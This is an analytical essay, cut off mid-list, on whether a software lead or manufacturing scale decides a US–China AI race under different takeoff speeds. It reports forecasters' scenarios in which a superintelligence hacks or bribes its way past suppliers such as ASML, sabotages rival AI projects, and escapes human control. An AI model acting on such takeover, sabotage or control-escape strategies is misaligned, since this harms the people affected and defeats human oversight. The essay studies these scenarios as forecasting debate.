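# Software lead or factory scale: how takeoff speed decides which matters more in an AI race

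## What the dispute is about and the terms it needs

The United States develops the world's most capable AI models, and China makes far more of the world's goods. Analysts disagree about which country would gain more if AI became able to do most human work, and much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If AI software improves fast enough, the country with the best models may gain a lead its rival can't close before that rival can open a new factory. If progress has to wait for chips, power plants and robots, the country that builds those things fastest has the advantage. A third group thinks that how widely a country's firms and public bodies use AI matters more than either advantage.

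Both advantages can be roughly measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American developers have made every model that has topped the index since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The gap may have shrunk since. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models now come from China, so the current gap is probably closer to four months than seven.

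The size of China's manufacturing lead over the United States depends on what one counts. Aris (2026), in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, reports World Bank data on value added, which excludes the materials and parts that manufacturers buy. On that measure, China has about 28% of the world total and the United States about 17%, so China's share is a little over one and a half times as large. The Council on Competitiveness' *Global Manufacturing Power Is Concentrating* (2025) puts China's share at 35%, nearly three times the American share. The economist Richard Baldwin (2025), in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*, calculates from OECD data up to 2022 that China makes more manufactured goods than the next eight producers combined. A fair middle figure is that China makes about twice as many goods as the United States.

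It is an average over very different industries, though, including computer chips, which AI cannot do without. According to CSIS's *Measuring China’s Manufacturing Might*, China leads the world in batteries and electric cars but still trails in chips and aircraft, and its chipmakers depend on imported equipment.

The dispute is about whether a country whose best AI model is four to seven months ahead would win an AI race against a country that makes about twice as many goods.

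### Takeoff, effective compute and the explosions

The idea behind the dispute goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

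Good's argument leaves open what designing a better machine involves. A better training algorithm can run on chips already in a data centre, while a factory has to manufacture a better chip. Sixty years later, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the Oxford research institute Forethought split Good's single loop into three along these lines in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

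Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A common measure of progress is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A developer can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding a training method that needs half the computation. Researchers count increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they are so large. Forethought estimates that about three orders of magnitude separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. In early 2025 effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Better algorithms contributed roughly a factor of three, and extra computing power contributed most of the rest.

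A software intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed. The idea is very important for a race between countries because this progress requires no new chips or factories. A full-stack intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that also needs AI-driven gains in chip technology and chip production.

An industrial explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in physical output once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. At present, a country that doubles its factories soon runs out of people to staff them. If it can manufacture the workers too, it no longer faces that limit and can put most of its output into further growth. The machinery overlaps with that of a full-stack explosion, which yields more and better AI, since robots able to build a chip factory could build most other kinds of factory.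 But an industrial explosion increases the output of everything, from steel to drones.

Whether a loop speeds up or slows down depends on its returns. For software, researchers call the returns r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above one, the doubled workforce produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below one, automation causes a burst of progress that then slows.

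### Three loops and how long each takes to turn

The software loop begins when AI takes over the research and engineering at companies such as OpenAI. This work includes improving training algorithms, generating artificial training data, and finding ways to get more out of a finished model. In each turn of the loop, the AI finds a better method, the company uses it to train a new model, and the new model takes over the research. Training is the slow step, taking about three months for a frontier model. Improvements made after the main training can take only days. Forethought cites estimates that selected techniques of this kind improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more computing power would.

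In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of the semiconductor industry: the design work at Nvidia, the process engineering at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the development of the machines that the Dutch company ASML sells for printing the finest circuits. This research gets more computing power from each chip without adding factories. Factories need months to bring a new technology into their production lines, and then many more months to print enough of the new chips to matter. The authors assume it takes about a year to print as large a stock of chips as already exists. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a figure consistent with this: about half of the world's AI computing power comes from chips made in the past year. The delay also varies within the industry. Manufacturers can often start printing a new Nvidia design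 straight away, whereas an advance at ASML has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machine.

The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the fabs (factories that make computer chips). The additional chips train and run the AI that designs better robots. One turn of the loop takes years because a fab takes years to build.

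A looser version of this loop already runs on human labour. AI companies earn money from the chips they have and spend it on more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading developers' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year, and their revenues four- to fivefold. The loop can therefore start without robots, which matter later, when a shortage of construction crews and technicians would otherwise hold it back.

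Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate the three loops in this order: software, chip technology, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate their own training data. Chip research is mostly virtual, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in firms outside the AI companies, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI to advance.

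The last of those reasons looks the weakest. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked something to direct them. If Binder is right, capable robots could arrive fairly soon after automated researchers.

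The order also depends on the delays, so it would still hold if AI took over software research and chip research on the same day. A developer could train four generations of models, at three months each, in the year it takes to print a second stock of chips. AI might well shorten the slow steps, for example by finding quicker ways to build a fab, but it would have to become more capable first, and the software loop is the quickest way for it to improve.

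The loops are also cumulative. The software loop continues when chip research joins it, and both continue when robots start building fabs. This gives three kinds of explosion: one driven by software alone, one by software and chip technology together, which the authors call an AI-technology explosion, and a full-stack version driven by all three loops. They think acceleration becomes more likely with each added loop, from about 50% for software alone to about 90% for all three.

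They estimate that the software loop could run for about 12 orders of magnitude before it meets physical limits, the chip technology loop for about 6, and the chip production loop for about 5 using energy captured on Earth. They admit that these estimates are very rough. On these numbers, a software explosion that reached its limit would still leave a further gain of a hundred billion times for whoever could design and build the hardware.

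### Who controls each kind of explosion

From the inputs that each explosion needs, the Forethought authors work out who would control it.

| Kind of explosion | Who controls it | Countries likely to be involved | How concentrated power becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very concentrated |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the semiconductor supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | More distributed |
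| Full-stack | Owners of chips and algorithms, the semiconductor supply chain, and many parts of the industrial base | United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states, many others | Broadly distributed |

The first row follows from the fact that most AI computing power is in the United States and most frontier developers are American. The authors think a large explosion could leave power with one country or even one company. In the second row, the leader needs its allies because no American firm can replace TSMC or ASML at short notice.

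China appears only in the third row. A full-stack explosion draws on mining, construction and energy, so it favours countries that can expand all three quickly because they have a strong industrial base and regulators who permit the expansion. The authors name China and Saudi Arabia, and suggest that authoritarian states might have a general advantage over democracies. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether such a state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do) and still win the race to industrial dominance.

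The table does not settle that. The United States appears in every row, but the number of others it has to share control with changes from top to bottom. The rows are also not mutually exclusive. A country could come out of a software explosion far ahead and carry that advantage into the industrial phase, or its software gains could run out early and leave it still competing with its rival's factories. The table also lists who holds the inputs, and holding an input is worth less if others can buy it, copy it or do without it.

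### Two speeds under one name

People who write about "takeoff speed" often conflate how quickly software improves at the start with how quickly factories multiply once robots can build them. 80,000 Hours divides opinion into a camp that expects a "faster" takeoff and one that expects a "slower" takeoff. The faster camp expects algorithms to drive an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. The slower camp thinks algorithms will contribute little and expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. These labels mainly describe the early speed of software progress, and much less the speed of factory growth.

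Software progress and industrial growth can each be fast while the other is slow. Binder uses the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy with those production methods could grow if machines did all the work, and finds that physical output would double about once a year. The calculation assumes AI that can do human work, but no superintelligence or other new technology. Industry would therefore still grow faster than it ever has in any country, even if software stopped improving once the robots arrived.

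AI could instead advance quickly inside data centres while the physical world keeps roughly its present pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time for robot production across all categories at about three years, and output cannot rise much above the current trend until new factories open. By contrast, software efficiency, at a threefold gain per year, doubles in under eight months.

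From here on, software speed means how fast AI improves through better software, and industrial speed means how fast physical capacity grows. The natural unit for industrial speed is the doubling time, which is how long it takes a stock, such as robots or factories, to double.

The two countries' advantages are measured in different units. A software lead is the calendar time by which one country's best AI is ahead of the other's. The manufacturer's advantage is the ratio between the two countries' installed bases, meaning the robots, machine tools and factories each has when takeoff begins. The doubling time of automated industry converts one into the other. If industry doubles every year, starting with twice the factories equals a year's head start, and a seven-month software lead does not make up for it. If industry doubles every three months, the same advantage equals only three months,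 and the software leader wins comfortably. The crossover is the combination of software lead, doubling time and starting size at which the advantage passes from one country to the other.

That calculation assumes that the leader can turn better models into working factories at once, and that its lead doesn't shrink in the meantime. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to others by sale, copying, publication, hiring or theft, tends to shrink that lead from the first day.

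## The case that the lead in AI software decides

On this view, the lead in AI software decides the race before factory scale matters. The country with the best models automates AI research first, and within months its AI is far better than its rival's. The country then uses that AI to take the lead in everything else, including manufacturing.

The fullest version of this case comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at everything. In the scenario, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028. Many readers thought this underrated China, and the project's reply, *Why America Wins*, explains the reasoning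 behind the forecast. The forecast has held up so far, since the best Chinese models are now about four months behind.

### Why chips come before talent and energy

The case starts with computing power, which Kokotajlo told TIME is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The United States has about five times as much as China. TSMC makes the world's best chips with equipment from America and its allies, and the US government has restricted sales of those chips to China since 2022.

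A fivefold advantage gives the United States only a few months' lead because the lead depends on how many chips a single project can use, and competing American companies divide theirs among themselves. The AI Futures Project assumes that China will pool most of its chips in one national effort, with about 10% of the world's AI computing power. It expects the leading American company to have 15–20%, a range that also appears in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. On these assumptions, the American project stays ahead even if Chinese buyers keep smuggling chips and the US government doesn't combine its companies' efforts.

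China could escape the shortage by making its own advanced chips, but probably not in time. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is well behind TSMC, and the most advanced production needs a chip-printing machine that only ASML has built. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of good chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to equipment and parts. The project expected the crucial period of the intelligence explosion to come in 2027 and 2028. The argument depends heavily on those dates, and the project accepts that an explosion in the 2030s would leave China in a strong position.

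Energy matters less on this timetable. China can add power plants much faster than the United States can, but as long as chips are scarcer than power, the United States only needs enough power to run the chips it has. The project thinks the United States can do that through 2028.

China's talent is a more serious objection, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The project replies that developers learn each other's methods from published papers, from using each other's models and by hiring each other's staff, so neither country is likely to get far ahead on algorithms alone. The supply of chips for testing ideas also limits how much extra researchers can help. In a case the project modelled, AI expanded the research workforce a thousandfold and every AI researcher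 was as good as the best human, but progress became only 25 times faster. The project concludes that it would hardly matter if China one day had two to four times as much talent.

The project's conclusion is probably right, but not for the reason it gives. If speed rises as a fixed power of the size of the workforce, and a thousand times the talent gives 25 times the speed, then four times the talent gives almost twice the speed. A country that found better algorithms twice as fast could well close a gap of a few months. The stronger reason is that once AI does the research, the size of a country's research workforce depends on how many chips it has to run AI on, and the number of scientists its universities produce no longer matters much.

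Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made a similar case in 2026. It urged policymakers to tighten controls on chips and to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It hopes these measures can give democracies a commanding lead by 2028, and warns that without them China will stay close to the frontier.

### From a six-month lead to half the world's industry

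The argument so far covers who reaches superintelligence first, but not why arriving a few months early should matter for long. Kokotajlo discussed this in a public exchange with Tom Davidson of Forethought in August 2025. Davidson had argued that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, but probably only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Kokotajlo thought this effort would be mostly unnecessary because people would copy a superintelligence's designs too slowly to matter.

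Davidson estimated that, at the speeds in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead is a gap of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about six years of progress at the pace of early 2025. He compared it to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. The difference in ability might be twice that between a typical expert and a top one.

Kokotajlo compared the same lead to one in military technology. If everything moves a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead is equivalent to a fifty-year lead at the normal pace. He argued that over the past century, a lead of 20 years in military technology, or at most 40, would have been enough for a country as small as Israel to defeat one as large as the United States.

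The weak point in this argument is the assumption that everything speeds up equally. In *AI 2027* the hundredfold speed-up applies to research on algorithms, and mines, factories and weapons tests need not speed up nearly as much. An army in 1975 with all the blueprints of 2025 would have had an enormous advantage, but it would still have had to build the weapons in the factories of 1975.

The claim needs an account of how the leader gets its factories, and Kokotajlo gave one. He imagined that Israel had superintelligence six months before the United States. He admitted that this setup was unlikely, because the United States has so many more chips that it would catch up fast. Israel would start by selling things that a superintelligence can produce with little industry, such as software, films, consulting and new drugs. It would spend the income on raw materials and labour, and convert its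 existing factories to make cheap, capable robots, which would build better factories. By the time the United States had comparable AI and was converting factories to build its first robots, Israel would be mass-producing very advanced robots and weapons.

At that point, Kokotajlo thought, the leader would own more than half of the world's productive capacity, measured by how useful it is for further growth. It could then stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them. Other countries couldn't use their money to catch up, because the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell only the second best. He thought that even a single company might manage this. The scenario requires that the leader's head start be long enough and that the rest of the world not attack it or impose a really strong blockade. A head start of years would be safe, but perhaps months would be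 enough.

A rough calculation shows how fast industry would have to grow. Suppose the leader has six months and other countries' output stays constant. The United States, with about 17% of world manufacturing, would have to grow its output nearly fivefold to overtake all other countries combined, which means doubling it about every two and a half months. A country that starts with half a percent would have to double its output every three and a half weeks. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. The required growth is smaller under Kokotajlo's way of counting, because an old factory that contributes nothing to a robot economy hardly counts, but it's hard to know how much smaller.

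Davidson did a similar calculation for a company. To grow from $1 trillion of machines and buildings to more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. He would have bet against that happening immediately after AI matches humans. After the exchange, he decided that the company would need to grow that fast only after the software explosion has ended, when it would have much better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. This made the scenario seem more plausible to him, but he would still bet against it.

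Outgrowing the whole world is the boldest part of the case, but the United States wouldn't need to do that to beat China. It has half of China's manufacturing output, so it would need about one more doubling than China to catch up.

### Whether ASML could hold out

Davidson also doubted that the leader could do all this alone. It would go faster with the machines and know-how of existing companies, and those companies can charge for their help. For example, the first developer of superintelligence might want to work with ASML on a much better chip-printing machine. ASML has no real competitor, so if it dislikes the terms, it can wait six months and deal with the second developer instead. The leader could try to do without ASML, but then the second developer could team up with ASML and partly catch up. TSMC is in a similar position. A large part of the profits might therefore go to the firms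 that own the scarce machines, and their governments could tax it.

Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence would find a way around a supplier that refused to sell. It might hack ASML and steal its data, buy the company in a hostile takeover, or bribe its employees to change sides. It might also offer ASML's suppliers so much money that they switched to supplying the AI company, which could then build its own machines in less than six months. ASML is close to the hardest case he could think of. Many firms in many countries sell robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing, and they would find it very difficult to all keep refusing.

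Davidson wasn't persuaded about ASML. Firms like it already expect hackers, and keep important knowledge on offline computers and in the heads of their staff. ASML also built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so a newcomer would lose months even if it were far more efficient. But he granted that the leader would be in a much stronger position if it could keep anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, for example by sabotage, because ASML would then have no rival developer to wait for. He said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

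Davidson is more convincing on the narrow question of machines and know-how, because an AI company can't acquire a supply chain by downloading it. But the dispute matters less for the United States and China than for a small country or a company acting alone. ASML and TSMC already work within limits set by Washington, and the second developer they might wait for could easily be another American company. In that case, their bargaining power would shift profits among the United States and its allies, and China would gain little.

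Near the end of the exchange Davidson listed what he saw as the biggest points of disagreement:

- How large the software intelligence explosion turns out to be.
- How fast industry is growing when that explosion finishes. This depends on how good the AI has become and on how hard it is to build robots that quickly build more robots.
- How long the leader is the only one with superintelligence. It could be indefinitely, if the leader is able and willing to sabotage everyone else.
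- Whether the leader can keep almost all the gains from trading with companies it needs. This depends on how persuasive its AI is and how quickly it could rediscover what those companies know.

### What the case needs

For a software lead to decide the race, software has to keep improving quickly on existing chips. This means that r, as defined earlier, has to stay above one long enough to gain several orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project's argument also requires a shortage of chips to slow research enough that China can't make up for the shortage with talent, but not so much that it prevents an explosion. Both conditions can hold, since 25 times the normal speed is still extremely fast. But the more a chip shortage slows research, the less a lead of a few months matters.

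The lead also has to last until the leader has made use of it. Software can't improve forever, and once the leader's progress slows, others will reach about the same level. Davidson pointed out that if the industrial explosion still has years to go by then, these rivals can catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, with the leader's factories already far ahead by the time its rivals have equally good AI.

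That depends on turning designs into machines quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical output will take off later and more slowly than AI, beginning with a stage in which AI directs human workers. Kokotajlo described a much faster route, in which superintelligences work out the theory of microscopic machines in advance, rent thousands of laboratories for the few experiments they need, and have the machines working in under three months. He gave this a probability between 5% and 50%. If that route fails, the leader has to rely on converted factories and ordinary robots, and the installed base matters most in that case. Some people who hold this position also expect a lead to have uses that need no factories, such as sabotaging a rival's AI projects.

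Finally, the owner has to control the AI and choose to use it for this purpose. A faster takeoff makes control harder. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025) has two endings, and in the one with the fast takeoff, the United States wins the race and then loses control of its AI. Romeo Dean, who also worked on *AI 2027*, attributes both results to the fast takeoff, which favours the country that starts with more computing power and leaves less time to work out how to keep the AI under control.

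A government that wanted to use its lead to outgrow the world might have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad. It would also face rivals with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still can't dictate to Russia. A much larger economy might eventually produce defences good enough to change that, but the leader would have to build those too.

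### What the AI Futures Project changed in 2026

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, was late 2029. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved his median up to mid-2028, and that his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was that AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. They judged that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a chance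 of about 50% that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028.

These dates are sooner than the project expected at the start of the year but later than those *Why America Wins* relied on, which weakens the argument about fabs. The essay had the decisive period ending in 2028, some years before China could make good chips in quantity. In July, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) announced the project's next scenario, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. If American export controls stay leaky and China's chip industry is ready in the early 2030s, a 2030 arrival would come only shortly before China could make those chips.

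The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* opens by stating that its authors don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. They also don't expect humans to stay in control of their AI as it becomes superintelligent, if the race continues. The case that a software lead decides the race depends on both a lead and human control, among other things. The authors still believe that a short lead could be decisive if the AI obeyed its owners, because a tiny group would then control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of its options would amount to taking over the world.

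*Why America Wins* said its authors would be happiest if the United States and China stopped racing, but its practical advice was to enforce the chip controls. The later *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the two countries to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under that deal, all AI research would become public and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the frontier, so the United States would deliberately give up its software lead.

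## The case that manufacturing scale decides

The opposing case is that AI progress will soon depend on how fast a country can build. AI runs on chips and electricity, and it needs machines to act in the physical world. If better software alone can't keep AI improving, the country that adds chips, power plants, robots and factories fastest will end up with the most AI and the most uses for it. A few months' lead in models would then matter little, and China would probably win.

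### When software has to wait for hardware

Forethought describes three ways takeoff could go, and two of them support this case. In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs aren't enough to make progress accelerate. A full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, because fabs take years to build, and only later becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion fades after about three orders of magnitude, and the hardware-driven growth that follows starts fairly slowly. Software gains six orders of magnitude or more only in the rapid scenario, which produces AI good enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking before progress slows. Forethought thinks strategists have neglected the two slower scenarios.

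In the bumpy scenario, a software leader could get at most three orders of magnitude ahead of a rival that hadn't started, and the gap would shrink as the rival made the same gains. By comparison, Davidson estimates that a six-month lead in *AI 2027* is worth about six orders of magnitude. A leader who was three orders of magnitude ahead would have better robot designs than its rival, but it would still need factories to build the robots.

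Physical growth also has a more dependable feedback loop than software research. If robots can make everything that robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design raises the returns further. Returns to software research could fall, since each new idea may be harder to find than the last. Forethought therefore gives the chip production loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, against about 50% for the software loop. Scarce raw materials could weaken the physical loop, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The estimates also leave out regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

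China's advantage in building is especially large in electricity. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that every year China's electricity demand grows by more than Germany's total annual consumption, and that China consistently has about twice the generating capacity it needs. The usable surplus is smaller, because solar and wind farms can't run on demand. The United States would also need Chinese equipment to catch up quickly. According to USCC's *Power Surge* (2025), a report from the congressional commission on China, more than half of America's imported grid batteries and low-voltage transformers come from China.

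The AI Futures Project gave energy little weight because it expected chips to run short first in 2027 and 2028. In a takeoff that lasts ten years, both countries would have time to make many more chips, and power could well become a tighter limit than chips.

### Why authoritarian states might build faster

Forethought lists a strong industrial base and permissive rules as possible advantages for China and the Gulf states in a full-stack explosion, and adds that authoritarian governments might be able to keep savings higher than democracies can.

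Savings matter because a robot economy grows by turning its output into more robots instead of consumer goods. If we ignore wear and tear, its growth rate is the share of output it reinvests multiplied by its output per unit of capital. Suppose an authoritarian state that reinvests 60% of its output doubles its industry every year. A democracy with the same technology, whose voters accept only 30%, would double its industry every two years. After four years, the authoritarian economy would be 16 times its original size and the democracy's four times. If the authoritarian state had started with twice as many factories as the democracy, it would then have eight times as many.

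Over several years, the rate of reinvestment could matter more than the initial number of factories, and a higher rate could make up for a late start. If two countries have equal industry, and one begins automating a year after the other but grows at twice the rate, the later one catches up a year after it begins.

This is one way a state could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance, a possibility Davidson and MacAskill discussed on Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*, in January 2026. In March, the economist Phil Trammell discussed on the same podcast whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

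The savings argument is weaker than it appears from the sums, because democracies can also invest heavily when the returns are high enough. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported in June 2026 that the biggest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion that year on computing clusters. That is about 2% of American GDP, spent voluntarily. An investment in robots that doubled every year would attract far more.

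Getting permission to build is a more serious problem for the United States. The Carnegie report says that American projects still move faster than those in most countries, but that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain them. Heatmap, an energy news site, reported in 2026 that 75% of Americans oppose data centre development in their area.

Even so, the United States is building twice as much gas power as China, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor reported in the Washington Examiner's *US pulls ahead of China in building natural gas to power AI data centers*. In the first half of 2026, the gas projects under development already exceeded the total for 2025 by 50%, largely because of AI. The comparison makes the United States look a little better than it should, since China relies much more on coal and solar. But it suggests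 that the United States can build quickly when companies want the power badly enough.

Authoritarian governments have political limits too. The German research institute MERICS warns that robots could disrupt China's labour market enough to strain the Communist Party's social contract with the public. A government that can overrule objections to a new factory may still fear millions of unemployed workers. So far, Beijing has judged the gains worth the risk.

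### Where the first self-replicating robots would be built

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson gives a different reason to expect the industrial explosion to happen mostly outside the United States. He assumes the United States leads on AGI and asks what American companies would do with it.

American AI companies would have a huge supply of cognitive labour, but that labour is worth most when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials, which AI can't supply by itself. Economists call such inputs complements, because having more of one makes the others more valuable. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so these companies would compete fiercely to sell their services abroad.

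In Davidson's example, an American superintelligence tells German workers how to use their existing machines to build new and better ones, including robots. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany, so the original distribution of factories tends to persist. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI, and most of the first self-replicating robots, to be outside the United States even if it has a big lead in AI.

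As a rough guide, if countries built the first robots in proportion to their current manufacturing, about 17% would be American, 28% Chinese and 55% from elsewhere. To build half of them, American factories would have to switch to making robots about five times as effectively as factories in the rest of the world.

The US government could ban the sales, but Davidson argues that a ban would massively reduce the AI companies' revenues and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

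Davidson is less sure who would profit. A single American company with a monopoly on advanced AI could charge so much that it kept most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of them. He also asks whether American firms could gradually buy up the world's factories, or tell their AI not to help foreigners copy the new technology. Ownership would matter a great deal in peacetime, but in a serious conflict location would probably matter more, because a government can seize the factories on its own soil whoever owns them.

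The argument doesn't show that China would win, though. Germany is an American ally, and the United States could sell AI to German firms while refusing to sell it to Chinese ones. Chinese factories would then have to wait for Chinese AI. At the current gap the wait would be about four months, but in a fast software explosion a wait of that length could mean a much larger difference in AI ability than it does now.

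### Analysts who start from today's industry

Other analysts reach similar conclusions without starting from AGI. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the strongest claim, that only China is currently in a position to automate manufacturing fully. It argues that once robots make robots, each robot will help make the next one cheaper and better, and other countries will find it extremely hard to catch up. A typical robot arm already costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China, and even parts labelled as American rely heavily on Chinese components and materials.

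SemiAnalysis thinks the main benefit of having factories nearby is faster learning, and gives the example of consumer drones. When the American camera company GoPro developed a drone, each new version took several weeks because its factories were in Asia. Its Chinese competitor DJI, based in Shenzhen, could get any part within hours. By 2016 DJI had a slightly cheaper drone with a 50% longer battery life, while some of GoPro's drones lost power during operation. GoPro later stopped making drones.

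One failed product is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A firm that needs three weeks for each prototype gets about 17 attempts a year, and a firm that needs three days gets about 120. To keep up, the slower firm would have to learn seven times as much from each attempt. Much better AI might make that possible by testing designs in simulation, but a four-month lead probably wouldn't be enough.

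SemiAnalysis assumes a kind of takeoff close to an industrial explosion, with general-purpose robots that can do any factory job and self-reinforcing growth in production. But it doesn't assume a software intelligence explosion or AI that is smarter than people.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu assume even less, only that robots will improve steadily. In *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* (2026), they argue that the country that deploys robots fastest will collect the most data, which will make its robots better and easier to deploy. China installed over 80% of the world's new humanoid robots in 2025. Schmidt and Xu concede that many Chinese humanoids can't reliably do skilled work, and MERICS thinks the robots' cost would have to fall by at least half to make them commercially viable. The data from these robots may not be very useful yet, though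 Chinese cities are opening training sites to collect better data.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, also treats the AI race as an industrial contest, but for him the product is computing power. Discussing his report *Voltcraft* on the podcast *Faster, Please!* in August 2026, he said that models are becoming more efficient, but using them at scale still takes an enormous number of chips. The race therefore depends, in his view, on who can build and install computing power around the world.

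He estimates that the United States now makes about 20 times as much computing power as China, and that by 2028 it could make eight times as many chips. He expects China to produce advanced chips in volume within five or six years. If the gap kept closing at the rate he projects, China would catch up in the early 2030s. He fears that it would then use subsidised production to drive competitors out of the market, as it did with solar cells and electric cars.

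Fedasiuk believes that takeoff has already begun. He said that we are living through "a fast takeoff" by the definitions of the late 2010s, and he thinks automated research could improve AI by another order of magnitude on current-generation chips. His industrial argument doesn't depend on these claims, since it needs only strong demand for computing power. If chipmaking is the industry that decides the race, his argument doesn't favour China yet, because the United States is well ahead until the 2030s.

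### Whether allied factories count for the United States

The American lead in computing power already depends on an ally, Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best chips. If Taiwan's fabs count toward the American total, German and Japanese factories arguably should too.

On the World Bank's figures, America's allies could cancel China's advantage in manufacturing scale by contributing only a fifth of what the rest of the world makes. By Richard Baldwin's measure, however, China makes more than its largest competitors combined, including the United States and several of America's largest allies.

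The kind of industry a country has matters as well as the amount. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners in eight parts of the AI economy. The G7 group dominates chips, cloud computing and digital services, and has a slight edge in communications networks. China dominates raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The report rates the two sides as equal in AI models.

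Each side depends on the other. Rhodium Group warns that China's hold on magnets, batteries and raw materials could disrupt the supply of robots to the United States and its partners. China still buys high-end robot parts from Western and Japanese firms, and chip-printing machines from ASML. The allies could probably replace Chinese magnets sooner than China could replace ASML, because refining metals is much easier than printing the most advanced chips. But they would have to start well before they needed the magnets.

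Allied companies also sell to China. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* that China is using imported lithography machines to become self-sufficient in chips. They want the allies to deny these exports to all of China by default and to restrict ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese fabs. Until the allies do so, some of ASML's output strengthens China's chip industry.

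SemiAnalysis is also pessimistic about the allies because Japan and South Korea have low birth rates and Europe is short of electricity. The point about birth rates is odd, since SemiAnalysis predicts robots that would make up for a shortage of workers. But robots would worsen Europe's electricity shortage.

Allied factories could remove much of China's advantage in starting size if the United States shares its AI with its allies and they limit their sales to China. These factories would do less to increase the speed of building, which matters more the longer takeoff lasts.

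### What has to be true

For manufacturing scale to decide the race, four things have to hold:

- Software gains slow down or run out before the leader has used them to build an industrial lead.
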